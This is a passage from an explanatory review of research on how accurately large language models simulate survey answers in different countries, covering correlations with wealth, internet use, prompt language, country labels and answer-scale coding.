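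Within countries, individuals' simulated and real preferences were usually positively correlated, but only weakly. On average, the correlation was positive in at least 97 percent of countries for risk-taking and patience, but in only 51 percent for trust, about what chance would produce. For GPT-4o, the trust correlation was positive in only 22 percent of countries. One possible reason is that the model predicted lower trust among people who rated their maths skills highly, whereas in the real survey those people were slightly more trusting.

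When a person's simulated preference was one unit higher, the real one was only 0.09 units higher on average. Controlling for age, gender and cognitive skills reduced this difference to about 0.02. The models had therefore reproduced some common differences between groups, such as younger and older people, but little else about individuals. They could hardly have done better, because the only other personal information in the personas was where the respondent lived.

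The simulation failed more badly at comparing countries. The researchers checked whether the simulated data reproduced published findings from the survey. They counted a finding as reproduced when its direction and statistical significance matched. The table shows the results, along with one of the best-known findings, that people in richer countries are more patient.

| Source of the answers | Individual-level findings reproduced (of 18) | Country-level findings reproduced (of 35) | Correlation of patience with GDP per person |
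|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | | | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 | 4 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14 | 1 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o mini, English prompts | 12 | 7 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 13 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14 | 6 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 | 9 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 5 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12 | 8 | 0.04 |

On average, the simulations reproduced about two-thirds of the individual-level findings but only a fifth of the country-level ones. Random country averages would reproduce about 2 of the 35 country-level findings, so GPT-4o mini with local-language prompts did no better than chance. A programming error discarded self-ratings of zero in the local-language run, so the model's two rows are not reliable evidence that English prompts work better.

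Depending on the model, the link between patience and economic development in these data was weak, absent or the opposite of the real one. Yet every model except GPT-3.5 reproduced at least 10 of the 18 individual-level findings. Checking the results for individuals in each country could therefore have given researchers false confidence in comparisons between countries.

The simulated answers also matched individuals slightly better in richer countries, with higher correlations and smaller absolute errors. The regression results imply that a country with ten times the GDP per person has a correlation at most about 0.02 higher. The correlation had no clear relationship with population or with the number of internet users, a rough proxy for how much text a country produces.

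### What matching individuals adds

Comparing averages can show that a model overestimates life satisfaction in Ethiopia. Researchers who plan to study how income, health or age relates to life satisfaction there also need to know whether the model gets those relationships wrong, which they can check by matching simulated individuals with real respondents.

Individual errors alone are a poor measure of evenness, however, because people are more predictable in some countries than in others. Suppose that among people with the same profile, half answer 6 and half answer 8 in one country, while half answer 3 and half answer 9 in another. Even the best prediction is off by an average of 1 point in the first country and 3 points in the second. Researchers could reduce this problem by fitting a regression to real respondents in each country and reporting how much larger the language model's error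 is than the regression's.

Individual-level accuracy can also be so low everywhere that it reveals little about differences between countries. Accuracy was close to zero in Wang's simulation of European Social Survey respondents, which a later section describes. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 100 World Values Survey respondents and 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. The models chose the person's exact answer roughly 30 to 40 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. The study doesn't report accuracy by country, and 100 people would be too few for that.

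### How large is the gap between countries?

The studies disagree about the size of the gap partly because they measure different things. The correlations of 0.86 for the United States and 0.65 for Saudi Arabia compare averages across questions within each country. The difference of at most 0.02 in the Global Preference Survey simulation is in how well a model ranks people within a country. Both results can be true, since a model can misjudge which policies Saudis favour while correctly predicting that young Saudis take more risks than old ones.

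Neither figure measures how well a model compares countries. The models did this badly in the two largest studies, even though one used long profiles and a single question and the other used short profiles and six preferences. In both studies, the models captured some differences between kinds of people much better than differences between countries.

Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar are rich and have very high internet use, so good results there are little evidence that simulation would work as well in Ethiopia or Chad. Egypt is a more relevant test for poorer countries, but it is the only such country the thesis covers, and its sample is small.

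All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and many are small, cheap versions. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the four models in the life-satisfaction study date from 2024 and early 2025. Collection of the simulated economic preferences ended in October 2025. Newer models may do better, but they didn't always do so in these studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced fewer country-level findings than Gemini 2.0 Flash, and *Synthetic Policymaking* reports that GPT-4o consistently outperformed the other models tested, including GPT-5.

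## Whether online text, wealth or language explains the gaps

In both the 59-country study by Jian and colleagues and the study of life satisfaction, errors tended to be smaller for countries with higher incomes and more internet use. Researchers usually treat both traits as signs of how much text a country produces. But poor countries also differ from rich ones in how unusual their opinions are, how precisely surveys measure those opinions and how well models handle their languages, and any of these differences could produce the same pattern.

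### Support for climate action in 125 countries

People in most countries underestimate how many of their compatriots would pay to fight climate change. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tests whether models can predict these misjudgements. The human data come from the 2021 and 2022 Gallup World Poll, which surveyed about 130,000 people, typically 1,000 per country. Interviewers asked them whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and what percentage of others in their country they thought would do so. Powdthavee and Geiger asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick to predict the average answer to the second question.

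The fullest prompt included the country's name and its average age, schooling, religiosity, income, inequality and temperature, along with the survey's figure for how many people were willing to pay. With this prompt, Claude's predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average, similar to the error of a regression fitted to survey data from other countries. Llama was off by 7 points, GPT-4o mini by 13 and Gemini by 15.

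Claude's predicted gaps between actual and perceived willingness had a correlation of 0.77 with the real gaps. This correlation overstates Claude's accuracy, because both gaps are calculated from the same survey figure for actual willingness.

Someone simulating an unsurveyed country would not have that figure. Given only the country's name, Claude missed by 7.6 points and Llama by 8.1. By a rough calculation from the regression results, guessing the average of all 125 countries for every country would miss by about 7 points, so the models may have added little knowledge of how countries differ.

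For all four models, errors were smaller in richer countries and in countries with more internet users. But depending on the model, internet use explained only 8 to 24 percent of the variation in error between countries (measured by R²), and GDP per person explained 11 to 27 percent. These percentages can't be added, because richer countries usually have more internet users. Errors by continent didn't follow wealth closely either. Claude's were largest in Asia, while Llama's were largest in South America and smallest in Europe and Africa.

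Some of the unexplained variation is luck, because a model can be almost exactly right on a single question about a country it generally simulates badly. Suppose errors followed a normal distribution around zero, the typical error were three times as large in the poorer half of countries as in the richer half, and nothing else mattered. Wealth would then explain only about 26 percent of the variation in the size of the errors. A low R² on one question is therefore weak evidence that wealth matters little.

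Powdthavee and Geiger attribute the pattern to training text that over-represents rich, connected countries, but one of their own experiments makes this doubtful. When they put poor countries' names on rich countries' figures, and vice versa, the average error changed by less than 1 point. With the full prompt, the models apparently relied almost entirely on the figures supplied rather than on what they had learned about the named country. The link between error and wealth was found with the same full prompts, so differences in what the models had learned about each country are an unlikely cause. Perhaps perceived willingness is harder to predict from such figures in poorer countries. If so, the regressions, which were not trained on text, should also have larger errors there.

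### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Using many questions reduces the role of luck. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party or bargaining in a restaurant. Ratings ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating of each scenario.

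Within a society, the models were good at identifying which scenarios people find more acceptable, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They were much worse at identifying which societies find a given scenario more acceptable (0.23 to 0.33), and they underestimated differences between societies by more than half.

Before comparing accuracy across societies, Eriksson and colleagues removed each society's overall offset. If a model's estimates for Turkey average half a point too low, they add half a point to each one and measure the error that remains. GPT-5's remaining error ranged from 0.60 points in the society it estimated most accurately to 1.34 in the one it estimated least accurately. In the 85 societies with a score on the Human Development Index, error fell as development rose, with correlations from −0.52 to −0.77 depending on the model. Development accounted for 27 to 59 percent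 of the variation in error, far more than wealth did in the climate study.

### Why typical societies look well simulated

This correlation could arise even if models had learned no less about poorer societies than about richer ones. A model might learn only the average rating of each scenario across all societies, and return those ratings whichever society the prompt names. Its error for a society would then be that society's distance from the average. If a rich society's ratings are typically 0.3 points from the average and a poor society's are 0.6, the errors would be 0.3 and 0.6, although the model has learned nothing specific about either society.

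In this survey, more developed societies tend to lie closer to the average, perhaps partly because 38 of the 90 societies are Western and so strongly influence it. The imaginary model's error would therefore be lower for more developed societies. The real models do distinguish between societies, but they shrink the differences so much that part of their error probably arises in the same way.

A model's error also depends on how widely a society's average ratings vary across the 150 scenarios. All four models exaggerate this spread, by 33 to 58 percent on average. Suppose a model rates one scenario −2 and another +2 in every society. Its error on each is 0.4 points where the real averages are −1.6 and +1.6, but 1.2 points where they are −0.8 and +0.8. Average ratings are more spread out in more developed societies, so a model that exaggerates the spread would have lower error there even if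 it treated every society alike.

Eriksson and colleagues used one regression for each model to predict its error from development, distance from the average and spread. The table shows how many standard deviations the error changes when development rises by one standard deviation.

| Model | Development alone | After controlling for distance and spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.75 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.52 | +0.15 |
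| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.66 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.77 | −0.17 |

With the controls, most of the link disappears, and for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the remainder is statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, development and spread are so closely correlated (0.71) that the regression can't cleanly separate them. Whatever the cause, a model that exaggerates how strongly people in a society approve or disapprove of things still gives researchers worse estimates for that society.

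In another analysis, Eriksson and colleagues measured how much of each society's departure from the average the models reproduced, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 meaning none. The figure was 0.18 to 0.29 in the West, 0.18 to 0.33 in Africa and 0.26 to 0.44 in Asia. By this measure, the models simulated Western societies no better than the others. Sampling noise in the survey lowers the figure most where real departures are small, which is probably the case in the West, so the higher figures for Asia don't prove that the models simulate Asian societies better.

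### Knowledge of events in different countries

Typicality is a much less plausible explanation for gaps in factual knowledge, because knowing what is true of most countries rarely helps answer a question about a particular event in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on notable events from 2015 to 2025 in 22 countries, plus a set of world events. They took the events from Wikipedia's yearly pages for each country and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write questions from the news articles cited there. DeepSeek-V3 also marked the answers, and its marks matched a human marker's in 88.5 percent of a sample of 200.

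The comparison between countries covers only events before 2023, to be fair to models with older training data. Accuracy was still at least 20 percentage points lower for nine countries than for the United States, and up to 40 points lower. When the questions were in English, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.73 with GDP, 0.55 with the Human Development Index and only 0.15 with population. GDP here is total GDP, not GDP per person, so a large, fairly poor country such as India ranks high.

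These results support the idea that models learn less about some countries. The weak link with population suggests that a country's population is a poor guide to how much models learn about it. But the number of questions per country varies greatly. Almeida and colleagues had 4,242 English questions about the United Kingdom but only 59 about Papua New Guinea, of which 34 concerned events before 2023. Longer lists of British and American events may include more obscure ones. If so, the questions about those countries are harder, and the true gaps are larger than the measured ones.

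Knowing about events also differs from knowing about opinions. A model may be unable to name the winner of a local election in Ethiopia but still correctly predict that most Ethiopians consider religion important.

### Studies that measure the text itself

Researchers can count how often a country appears in a model's training text when the developers publish that text. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) does this for 215 countries and territories in the text used to train OLMo-2. A few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, and most appear far less often.

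Such differences affect what models learn. According to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), how often a fact appears in training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024), the number of documents that mention a culture correlated with how many of its foods (rank correlation 0.67) and clothing items (0.54) a model had memorised. The model had memorised no clothing for about 60 percent of the 110 cultures. But these results concern facts and associations, not the accuracy of simulated surveys.

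Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the explanation directly in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*. For 21 pairs of a country and a language, they asked models to answer 94 World Values Survey questions in that language as a citizen of that country. They then compared the models' errors with each language's share of the world's websites, which runs from 49.7 percent for English to 0.0001 percent for Hausa and Shona. The logarithm of that share accounted for 72 percent of the variation in error for GPT-4 Turbo and 44 percent for the newer GPT-4o.

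These percentages are much higher than those for wealth or internet use in the climate study, but the way Kazemi and colleagues counted errors may inflate them. They treated an answer as wrong if it differed from the real average by at least 50 percent of that average. On a scale from 1 to 10, predicting 3 when the real average is 2 is an error, but predicting 5 when it is 8 is not. Countries where people answer near the bottom of the scale, for example because they judge many behaviours never justifiable, will therefore seem to be simulated less accurately. Ethical values were in fact one of three topics on which errors were noticeably higher for languages with little text online.

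Kazemi and colleagues also left out Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate despite having more websites than most languages in the study. Excluding it was defensible because the survey in China lacked several questions and worded others differently, but including it would probably have weakened the correlation. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for GDP per person or cultural similarity to wealthy countries, so their results can't show whether online text matters once wealth is held constant.

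Hindi and Swahili are exceptions. Models did comparatively well on both even though few websites use them, perhaps because many people in India and Kenya write in English. That would suggest text about a population matters even when it is in another language.

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, measured coverage of places instead of languages. They counted how often a billion-token sample of English web text mentioned the ten largest urban areas in each of 17 countries and territories. Across 35 base models, they then tested how closely the accuracy of simulated World Values Survey answers followed the models' scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. These scores explained 60 percent of the variation in accuracy between models for Canada, but only 8 percent for Myanmar and 6 percent for Pakistan. The relationship was closer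 for places whose cities appeared more often in the text (correlation 0.7).

Coverage therefore predicted where more capable models are also better simulators, but that doesn't mean it predicts where simulations are accurate. Using the most accurate model for each country, error was lowest for India and highest for Myanmar. Wealth alone can't explain this result, because India is much poorer than Canada and South Korea, which were also in the test. India's large amount of English text might explain it, but one country is weak evidence.

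None of these studies compares a country's coverage in a model's own training text with the model's survey error for that country while controlling for wealth and typicality. The larger comparisons still rely on internet use and GDP as proxies for coverage.

### Does language ability explain the gaps?

When Almeida and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 translate their questions into the main local language, average accuracy changed by less than 3 percentage points in 10 of 16 countries. It fell sharply for Ethiopia (Amharic) and Papua New Guinea (Tok Pisin), though bad machine translation may account for some of the fall. But the gaps between countries were already large when the questions were in English, so the language of the questions can't be their only cause.

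A model's skill in a language doesn't guarantee knowledge of its speakers' opinions either. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) prompted models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese to imagine the views of ten random people on World Values Survey topics, without naming a country. In Google's Gemma models, better performance in a language went with a closer match to its speakers' opinions. In OpenAI's models, there was no such link in languages other than English. All four languages have a large presence online, so these results are weak evidence about languages with less online text, such as Hausa or Burmese. The next section describes experiments that change the prompt language but not the named country.

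### Separating the remaining explanations

Rich countries with unusual opinions can help show whether models simulate some countries better because they are wealthy or because their opinions are typical. Liu and colleagues found that opinions in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Northern Ireland differ from those in most other countries. But their examples of countries that models consistently match poorly are Bangladesh, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Myanmar. Unusual opinions may therefore not be enough to make models simulate a country badly.

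But this result could also reflect how close each country's answers are to the American ones that models tend to give by default. *The Culture Within* (2026) found that naming a country improved a model's answers more when the name moved the model's internal state further from this default. Across 75 countries, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for three open models.

The table lists five other explanations for larger errors in poorer countries and a test for each.

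| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Their opinions are less typical | Give every country the average answers and see whether the same gaps appear |
| Translation changed the survey questions | Compare countries that used the same translated questionnaire |
| Their surveys are less reliable | Check whether two surveys of the same country also disagree more there |
| People use the answer scale differently | Remove differences in level and spread, then compare the order of the answers |
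| The questions are harder to predict there | See whether a regression fitted to human data also has larger errors |

Native speakers who checked the questionnaires for Kazemi and colleagues found that the Vietnamese version asked whether children suffer when a mother "spends too much time working", while the English version asked about a mother who works for pay. A model that answers the English question correctly could therefore appear wrong about Vietnam. But translation can't explain every failure. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire in the norms survey, and none of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries' ratings, whether Eriksson and colleagues asked in English or in Arabic.

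The norms survey also has a quality problem, because it used convenience samples in which students made up 70 percent of respondents in the average society. Students may differ more from the general public where few people attend university, so a model could describe a poor country's population correctly and still not match its sample. However, asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its ability to tell societies apart, so the student samples are a less likely explanation for its failure to do so. Adjusting for the precision of each society's averages left the link between error and development almost unchanged.

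Differences in how people use the rating scale can't fully account for the weaker results in Africa. Correlations between estimated and real ratings ignore level and spread, yet they were still lowest in African societies, at 0.76 to 0.79 compared with 0.86 to 0.91 in the West. Unusual norms or noisier averages could still explain the gap.

Kazemi and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much people disagree about a question and the error in simulated answers to it. In the norms study, by contrast, accuracy varied greatly between behaviours. GPT-5's estimates had an average correlation across societies of 0.62 for kissing but 0.07 for talking. The total amount of text about each society is the same in both cases, so it can't explain this difference. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in behaviour that some consider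 vulgar. If they are right, accuracy depends on how much people have written about a particular difference between countries, which a count of country names would not measure.

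## Experiments that change the prompt

Unlike a comparison between countries, an experiment can show which part of a prompt affects a model's accuracy. The researcher changes one part, such as the country label or the language, and keeps the model, the questions and the simulated people the same.

### What the country label adds

Wang ran the most thorough experiment on the country label, simulating respondents to 42 questions from the eleventh round of the European Social Survey on topics such as trust, politics, immigration, religion, health and happiness. Wang drew 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries and wrote a short first-person description of each respondent in English, using up to 20 facts about them. Two small open models from 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, then answered every question with a single number.

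The table shows how the median correlation across country means for the 42 questions changed with the contents of the prompt. When Wang ran identical prompts twice, the correlation for a typical question changed by 0.06, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

| What the prompt contained (Qwen2.5-7B) | Median correlation across countries |
|---|---|
| Age and gender | −0.03 |
| Country | 0.52 |
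| Country, age and gender | 0.52 |
| Full profile, including country | 0.44 |
| Full profile without country or region | 0.34 |

Age and gender alone gave the model no way to rank the countries, because European populations have a similar mix of both. Adding the country label raised the correlation to 0.52, and the label alone did equally well.

Adding more detail about the respondent did not consistently improve the results. Wang tested each group of related facts by adding it to a short profile and by removing it from the full profile. In both tests, including facts about education, work and income slightly lowered the correlation. Household income caused most of that drop, and it made the results worse even for questions about income.

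The full profile still produced a correlation of 0.34 without the country's name, probably because the other facts contain clues to the country. A simple text classifier identified the country from these profiles 28.7 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent by chance. It relied mostly on the categories for education, marital status and main activity, some of which are more common in certain countries.

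Country labels also affect larger models' answers, though not always in the right direction. Luther and Brown found that naming the country moved seven of their eight models closer to its culture. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 World Values Survey questions. Mentioning a country often changed the answers substantially, but sometimes made them less like real people's. Three of the four models did best when asked to forecast how people in the country would answer, rather than to play one of them.

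### Giving respondents the wrong country

To check that the model was using the country's name, Wang replaced it in each country's respondent profiles with the name of another country and left the rest of the profiles unchanged. If accuracy came only from the mix of people in each sample, the wrong name would not affect it.

On the 29 questions with ordinary numbering, the median correlation was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with the wrong name. Giving the wrong name instead of no name lowered the correlation for the typical question by about 0.10 (95 percent interval 0.003 to 0.142). The model therefore seems to use the name, although the interval only just excludes zero.

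However, when the prompts labelled respondents with a different country, for example Bulgarians as Finns, the simulated averages matched the named countries hardly any better than the respondents' real countries. The other facts in the profile probably still pointed towards the real country. Adding many details to a profile may therefore weaken the effect of the country label, which could help explain why the full profile did worse than the country alone.

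### Countries ranked backwards

On 11 of the 42 questions, Qwen ranked the countries in roughly the reverse of the real order. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, for the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Most of this reversal comes from the way the answers are numbered rather than from ignorance of Europe.

In the real survey, 1 means "agree strongly" and 5 means "disagree strongly", so tolerant countries have low averages. Survey researchers call such a question reverse-coded, because higher numbers mean less of what it asks about. Human respondents see a card that explains the numbers, but Wang's prompt gave only a short version of the question and "Scale: 1-5". If the model treats 5 as the strongest agreement, it gives tolerant countries high numbers and reverses the ranking, even if it has learned which countries are tolerant. Of the 11 reversed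 rankings, 10 were on reverse-coded questions.

Wang tested this explanation on 22 questions with four versions of the prompt, which either included or omitted the country label and either named the ends of the scale in words or gave only numbers. With only numbers, the label improved the rankings on ordinary questions and worsened them on reverse-coded ones. With named endpoints, it improved the rankings on all the ordinary questions and on 8 of the 10 reverse-coded questions in the main analysis, and the difference between the two kinds of question disappeared. Llama showed a similar pattern.

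Naming the endpoints of the answer scale raised the median correlation for full profiles on these 22 questions from about 0.32 to 0.65. The improvement would be smaller on a typical questionnaire, because Wang deliberately chose many reverse-coded questions. Still, adding these few words made more difference than adding any of the facts about respondents.

The result also weakens Wang's explanation for why Qwen ranked countries well on trust in the police, parliament and the courts, but backwards on health, household income and safety after dark. Wang suggests that models learn what people say publicly about a country better than what its residents say about their own lives. But on those last three topics, every question on which Qwen ranked countries backwards was reverse-coded, so the unexplained numbering is a simpler explanation. Wedgwood and colleagues also found that larger models still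 had difficulty with trust in institutions, although their study compared distributions of answers instead of rankings of countries.

### Ranking countries without representing their people

The label barely helped the models distinguish between people in the same country. Across both models and two ways of phrasing the prompt, the median correlation within countries never exceeded 0.028, while Wang's ordinary regression on background traits, described earlier, reached 0.21. Naming the endpoints also raised this correlation, from 0.010 to 0.079 on the 22 questions, but it was still well below the regression's.

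A model can rank countries correctly and still fail to predict how individuals within them differ. Suppose that, when asked about trust in the police, it answers 7 for every Finn and 5 for every Bulgarian, plus some random noise. Averaging hundreds of answers removes most of the noise, so Finland correctly comes out above Bulgaria. But a Finn who has just been robbed gets the same answer, on average, as a Finnish police officer. With 30 countries, the correlation between simulated and real country means could be close to 1, while the correlation between simulated and real individual answers within each country is close to 0.

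Wang's simulation behaved similarly. When Wang repeated the prompts, 95 percent of the variation among simulated people in the same country was random variation between runs. The differences in their answers therefore had almost nothing to do with who the respondents were.

The results also don't show whether the country label makes the model draw on survey findings or national stereotypes. Either could put countries in the right order when the stereotype is accurate. Wang cites earlier research in which people agreed about the character of different nations, but their views did not match the personality traits measured in those nations. If a model has learned similar reputations, it will give wrong answers wherever a country's reputation differs from what its people believe, and a high average correlation could hide these errors.

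The model failed, for example, to predict how individuals felt about their household income, even though the profile stated that income. Its predictions had a correlation of −0.15 with the real answers, while a regression did fairly well (0.47). The question is reverse-coded, with higher numbers meaning less comfort, so the model may have correctly linked higher income with more comfort but given the wrong numbers.

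A design error can also produce a high correlation with individuals' answers. An early version of Wang's profiles included seven facts that overlapped with the test questions. One question asked how many people the respondent could talk to about intimate matters, and the profile already contained the answer. Across respondents from all the countries combined, the correlation for that question fell from 0.85 to 0.04 after Wang removed the answer from the profile.

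Wang also found that the countries with the best simulated averages did not have the best simulated individuals. The simulation was more accurate for Switzerland than for Israel on averages (0.91 against 0.75), but less accurate on individuals (0.014 against 0.077). Across the 30 countries, the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy was −0.21, with a 90 percent interval from −0.49 to 0.10.

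The comparison shows that a researcher can't choose countries for individual-level work by checking how accurate their averages are. It doesn't establish that making averages more accurate makes individual predictions less accurate, because individual accuracy was so low in every country that it varied little. The country scores also mix questions with short and long scales, which inflates them in the same way as the pooled correlation described earlier.

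### Comparing the model with neighbouring countries

A simulation is useful only if it does better than what a researcher could do without it. Wang compared the simulation with a method that needs no language model, which estimates each country's average from the real averages of other countries in its region. This method was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. Its median error was 5.6 percent of the length of the answer scale, compared with 18 percent for Qwen with full profiles.

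The advantage was much smaller for rankings. The neighbours' averages had a median correlation of 0.55 with the real ones, against 0.44 for the full profiles and 0.52 for the country label alone. The difference between 0.55 and 0.52 is small enough to be chance. Adding GDP per person to the regional estimate raised its correlation to 0.62.

A large part of Qwen's error was the same in every country. Averaged over the questions, its answers were too high in all 30 countries, by 0.36 points in Finland to 1.40 in Bulgaria. Subtracting one fixed amount per question, calculated from real data, would remove 54 to 64 percent of the error, depending on the averaging method, and bring the model much closer to the neighbours' accuracy.

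But even the corrected answers would be only slightly more accurate than using the European average, which the researcher already had, for every country. For a question with Qwen's typical ratio of standard deviations across countries (0.28) and typical correlation (0.44), their root-mean-square error would be about 9 percent smaller.

These results probably understate what simulation can do now. Both models are small and old, and Wang ran the comparison with neighbours before naming the endpoints. Daryani and colleagues found that newer models come much closer to real national positions on the cultural map. Estimating a country's answers from its neighbours' surveys is also easier in Europe, where nearly every country has neighbours with good surveys. The method is weaker where the neighbours also lack surveys, or where a country differs sharply from them. Wang accepts that simulation might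 help with exploratory rankings in such places, if simulations on the same topic have done well when tested against real surveys.

### Asking in the respondents' own language

English prompts may lead a model to draw on what English speakers have written about a country instead of what its own people have written. Jian and colleagues tested this in 27 countries whose main language is Chinese, Arabic, Spanish or English. They used the World Values Survey's translations of the questions and wrote the persona and instructions in the same language as the questions. The test covered eight of the nine models from their 59-country study, leaving out Llama-2-7B because it handles languages other than English poorly.

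Average accuracy usually improved. The gains were modest for Chinese and more varied for Arabic and Spanish. Accuracy fell for the two Llama-3 models in Arabic-speaking countries and for Qwen2.5-3B in Spanish-speaking ones.

The most dramatic example is Jordan, on the question described earlier about choosing between freedom and security. Switching the prompt from English to Arabic raised Qwen2.5-72B's prediction of the share choosing security from 0 to 79.2 percent. The real share is 90 percent, so the error fell from 90 percentage points to 11.

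This change has at least two possible explanations. Prompting in Arabic may lead the model to draw on text written by people whose views are closer to those of Jordanians. But the Arabic prompt also used the wording that Jordanians had answered, so a difference in the meaning of the translated question could explain part of the gain. Even if the language was responsible, it may have moved the model towards a general Arab answer instead of a Jordanian one. Asking about an American in Arabic would help to separate these possibilities. If the model chose security for the American too, the language would be overriding the country label.

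Eriksson and colleagues found evidence that prompting models in local languages doesn't restore the differences between countries. They repeated their study of everyday norms for 16 societies, using the translations from the human survey. All four models still showed less variation between societies than the survey did.

### When better averages leave countries less equal

Changing the prompt language can raise scores for some countries and still widen the gap between countries. Suppose a model scores 0.70 for English-speaking countries, 0.62 for Arabic-speaking ones and 0.64 for Spanish-speaking ones. If prompts in Arabic raise the Arabic-speaking score to 0.64 and prompts in Spanish raise the Spanish-speaking score to 0.80, no group's score falls, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows from 0.08 to 0.16.

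Jian and colleagues found this pattern in half of the models. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst countries in the original English test and in the own-language test.

| Model | English prompts, 59 countries | Own-language prompts, 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.111 | 0.198 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.102 | 0.153 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.096 | 0.143 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.135 | 0.138 |
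| GLM-4-9B | 0.140 | 0.112 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.122 | 0.106 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.121 | 0.094 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.101 | 0.072 |

The 27 countries are a subset of the 59, so the gap between them with English prompts can't be larger than the figure in the first column. Own-language prompts must therefore have widened the gap for the first four models, by at least 0.087 for Qwen2.5-3B. For the other four, the smaller figures could reflect only the smaller number of countries. But Jian and colleagues also compared the two kinds of prompt on the same 27 countries, and they report that own-language prompts made accuracy in these four models more even or left it about as even.

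Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Mistral-7B and GLM-4-9B are small. The difference seems to depend on whether a model handles all the languages about equally well. The study covers only four languages, each with hundreds of millions of speakers and a lot of text online, so it can't show whether a prompt in Hausa or Burmese would help or hurt.

### Is the language worth changing if the prompt names the country?

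Other studies give less reason to expect that prompting in the respondents' own language improves accuracy. *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 2,000 people from a large Chinese online survey. It tested DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 on five questions, on topics such as foreign aid and the minimum wage, in both English and Chinese. Chinese prompts did not consistently improve accuracy. They helped most of the models on whether rich people deserve better medical care, and they helped Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o on a question about art. DeepSeek-V3 gained little on most of the questions, although a Chinese company developed it.

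These results don't directly contradict those of Jian and colleagues, who also found that prompting in Chinese helped only modestly. Qi and colleagues counted how often the simulated answer matched the individual's, and this score can change for reasons unrelated to understanding. On the question about medical care, Qwen2.5 was the most accurate model in English, at 54 percent, but it gave the same answer for 99.9 percent of low-income respondents, whatever else their profiles contained. If a model gives nearly everyone the same answer, changing the language could raise or lower its score just by changing that answer. The sample was also far from typical of China, because 1,662 of the 2,000 people had college degrees.

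*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) compared models' cultural profiles with those of China and the United States. Asking a model to answer from a country's perspective reduced the total distance from the two countries by 18.7 percent with English prompts but only 4.9 percent with Chinese prompts. The best combination of prompt language and perspective depended on the model. GPT-4.1 came close to both countries when the prompt named the country and used its language, while GPT-4o did so when the prompt named the country but was in English.

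*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025), a broader test of ten models in 11 languages, found that naming the culture in the prompt brought answers closer to those of real people than changing the prompt's language did. Doing both was no better than naming the culture in an English prompt. Translating a prompt that already names the culture may therefore not improve the results.

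Changing the prompt's language can also shift different models' answers in opposite directions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared prompts in English and in local languages, with the same country named in both. In that comparison, the local language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. Unless the two models started on opposite sides of the population's real values, one of them must have moved further from those values.

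### An early warning from 15 countries

Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024), in *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model*, showed how translation can distort comparisons between countries. They simulated 7,286 participants from an earlier experiment, in which people from 14 European countries and Israel read a news article about the economy. Some versions of the article blamed politicians, immigrants or both. Participants rated how much they agreed with the article and how willing they were to act on it.

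For each country, Kwok and colleagues estimated whether its people were more or less persuaded, and more or less willing to act, than the average participant. They then counted how often GPT-3.5 got the direction right, which would happen about 50 percent of the time by chance. The model was right 51 percent of the time when the English prompts did not name the country and 70 percent when they did. When the prompts were in the participants' own languages, the score fell and was no longer significantly better than chance.

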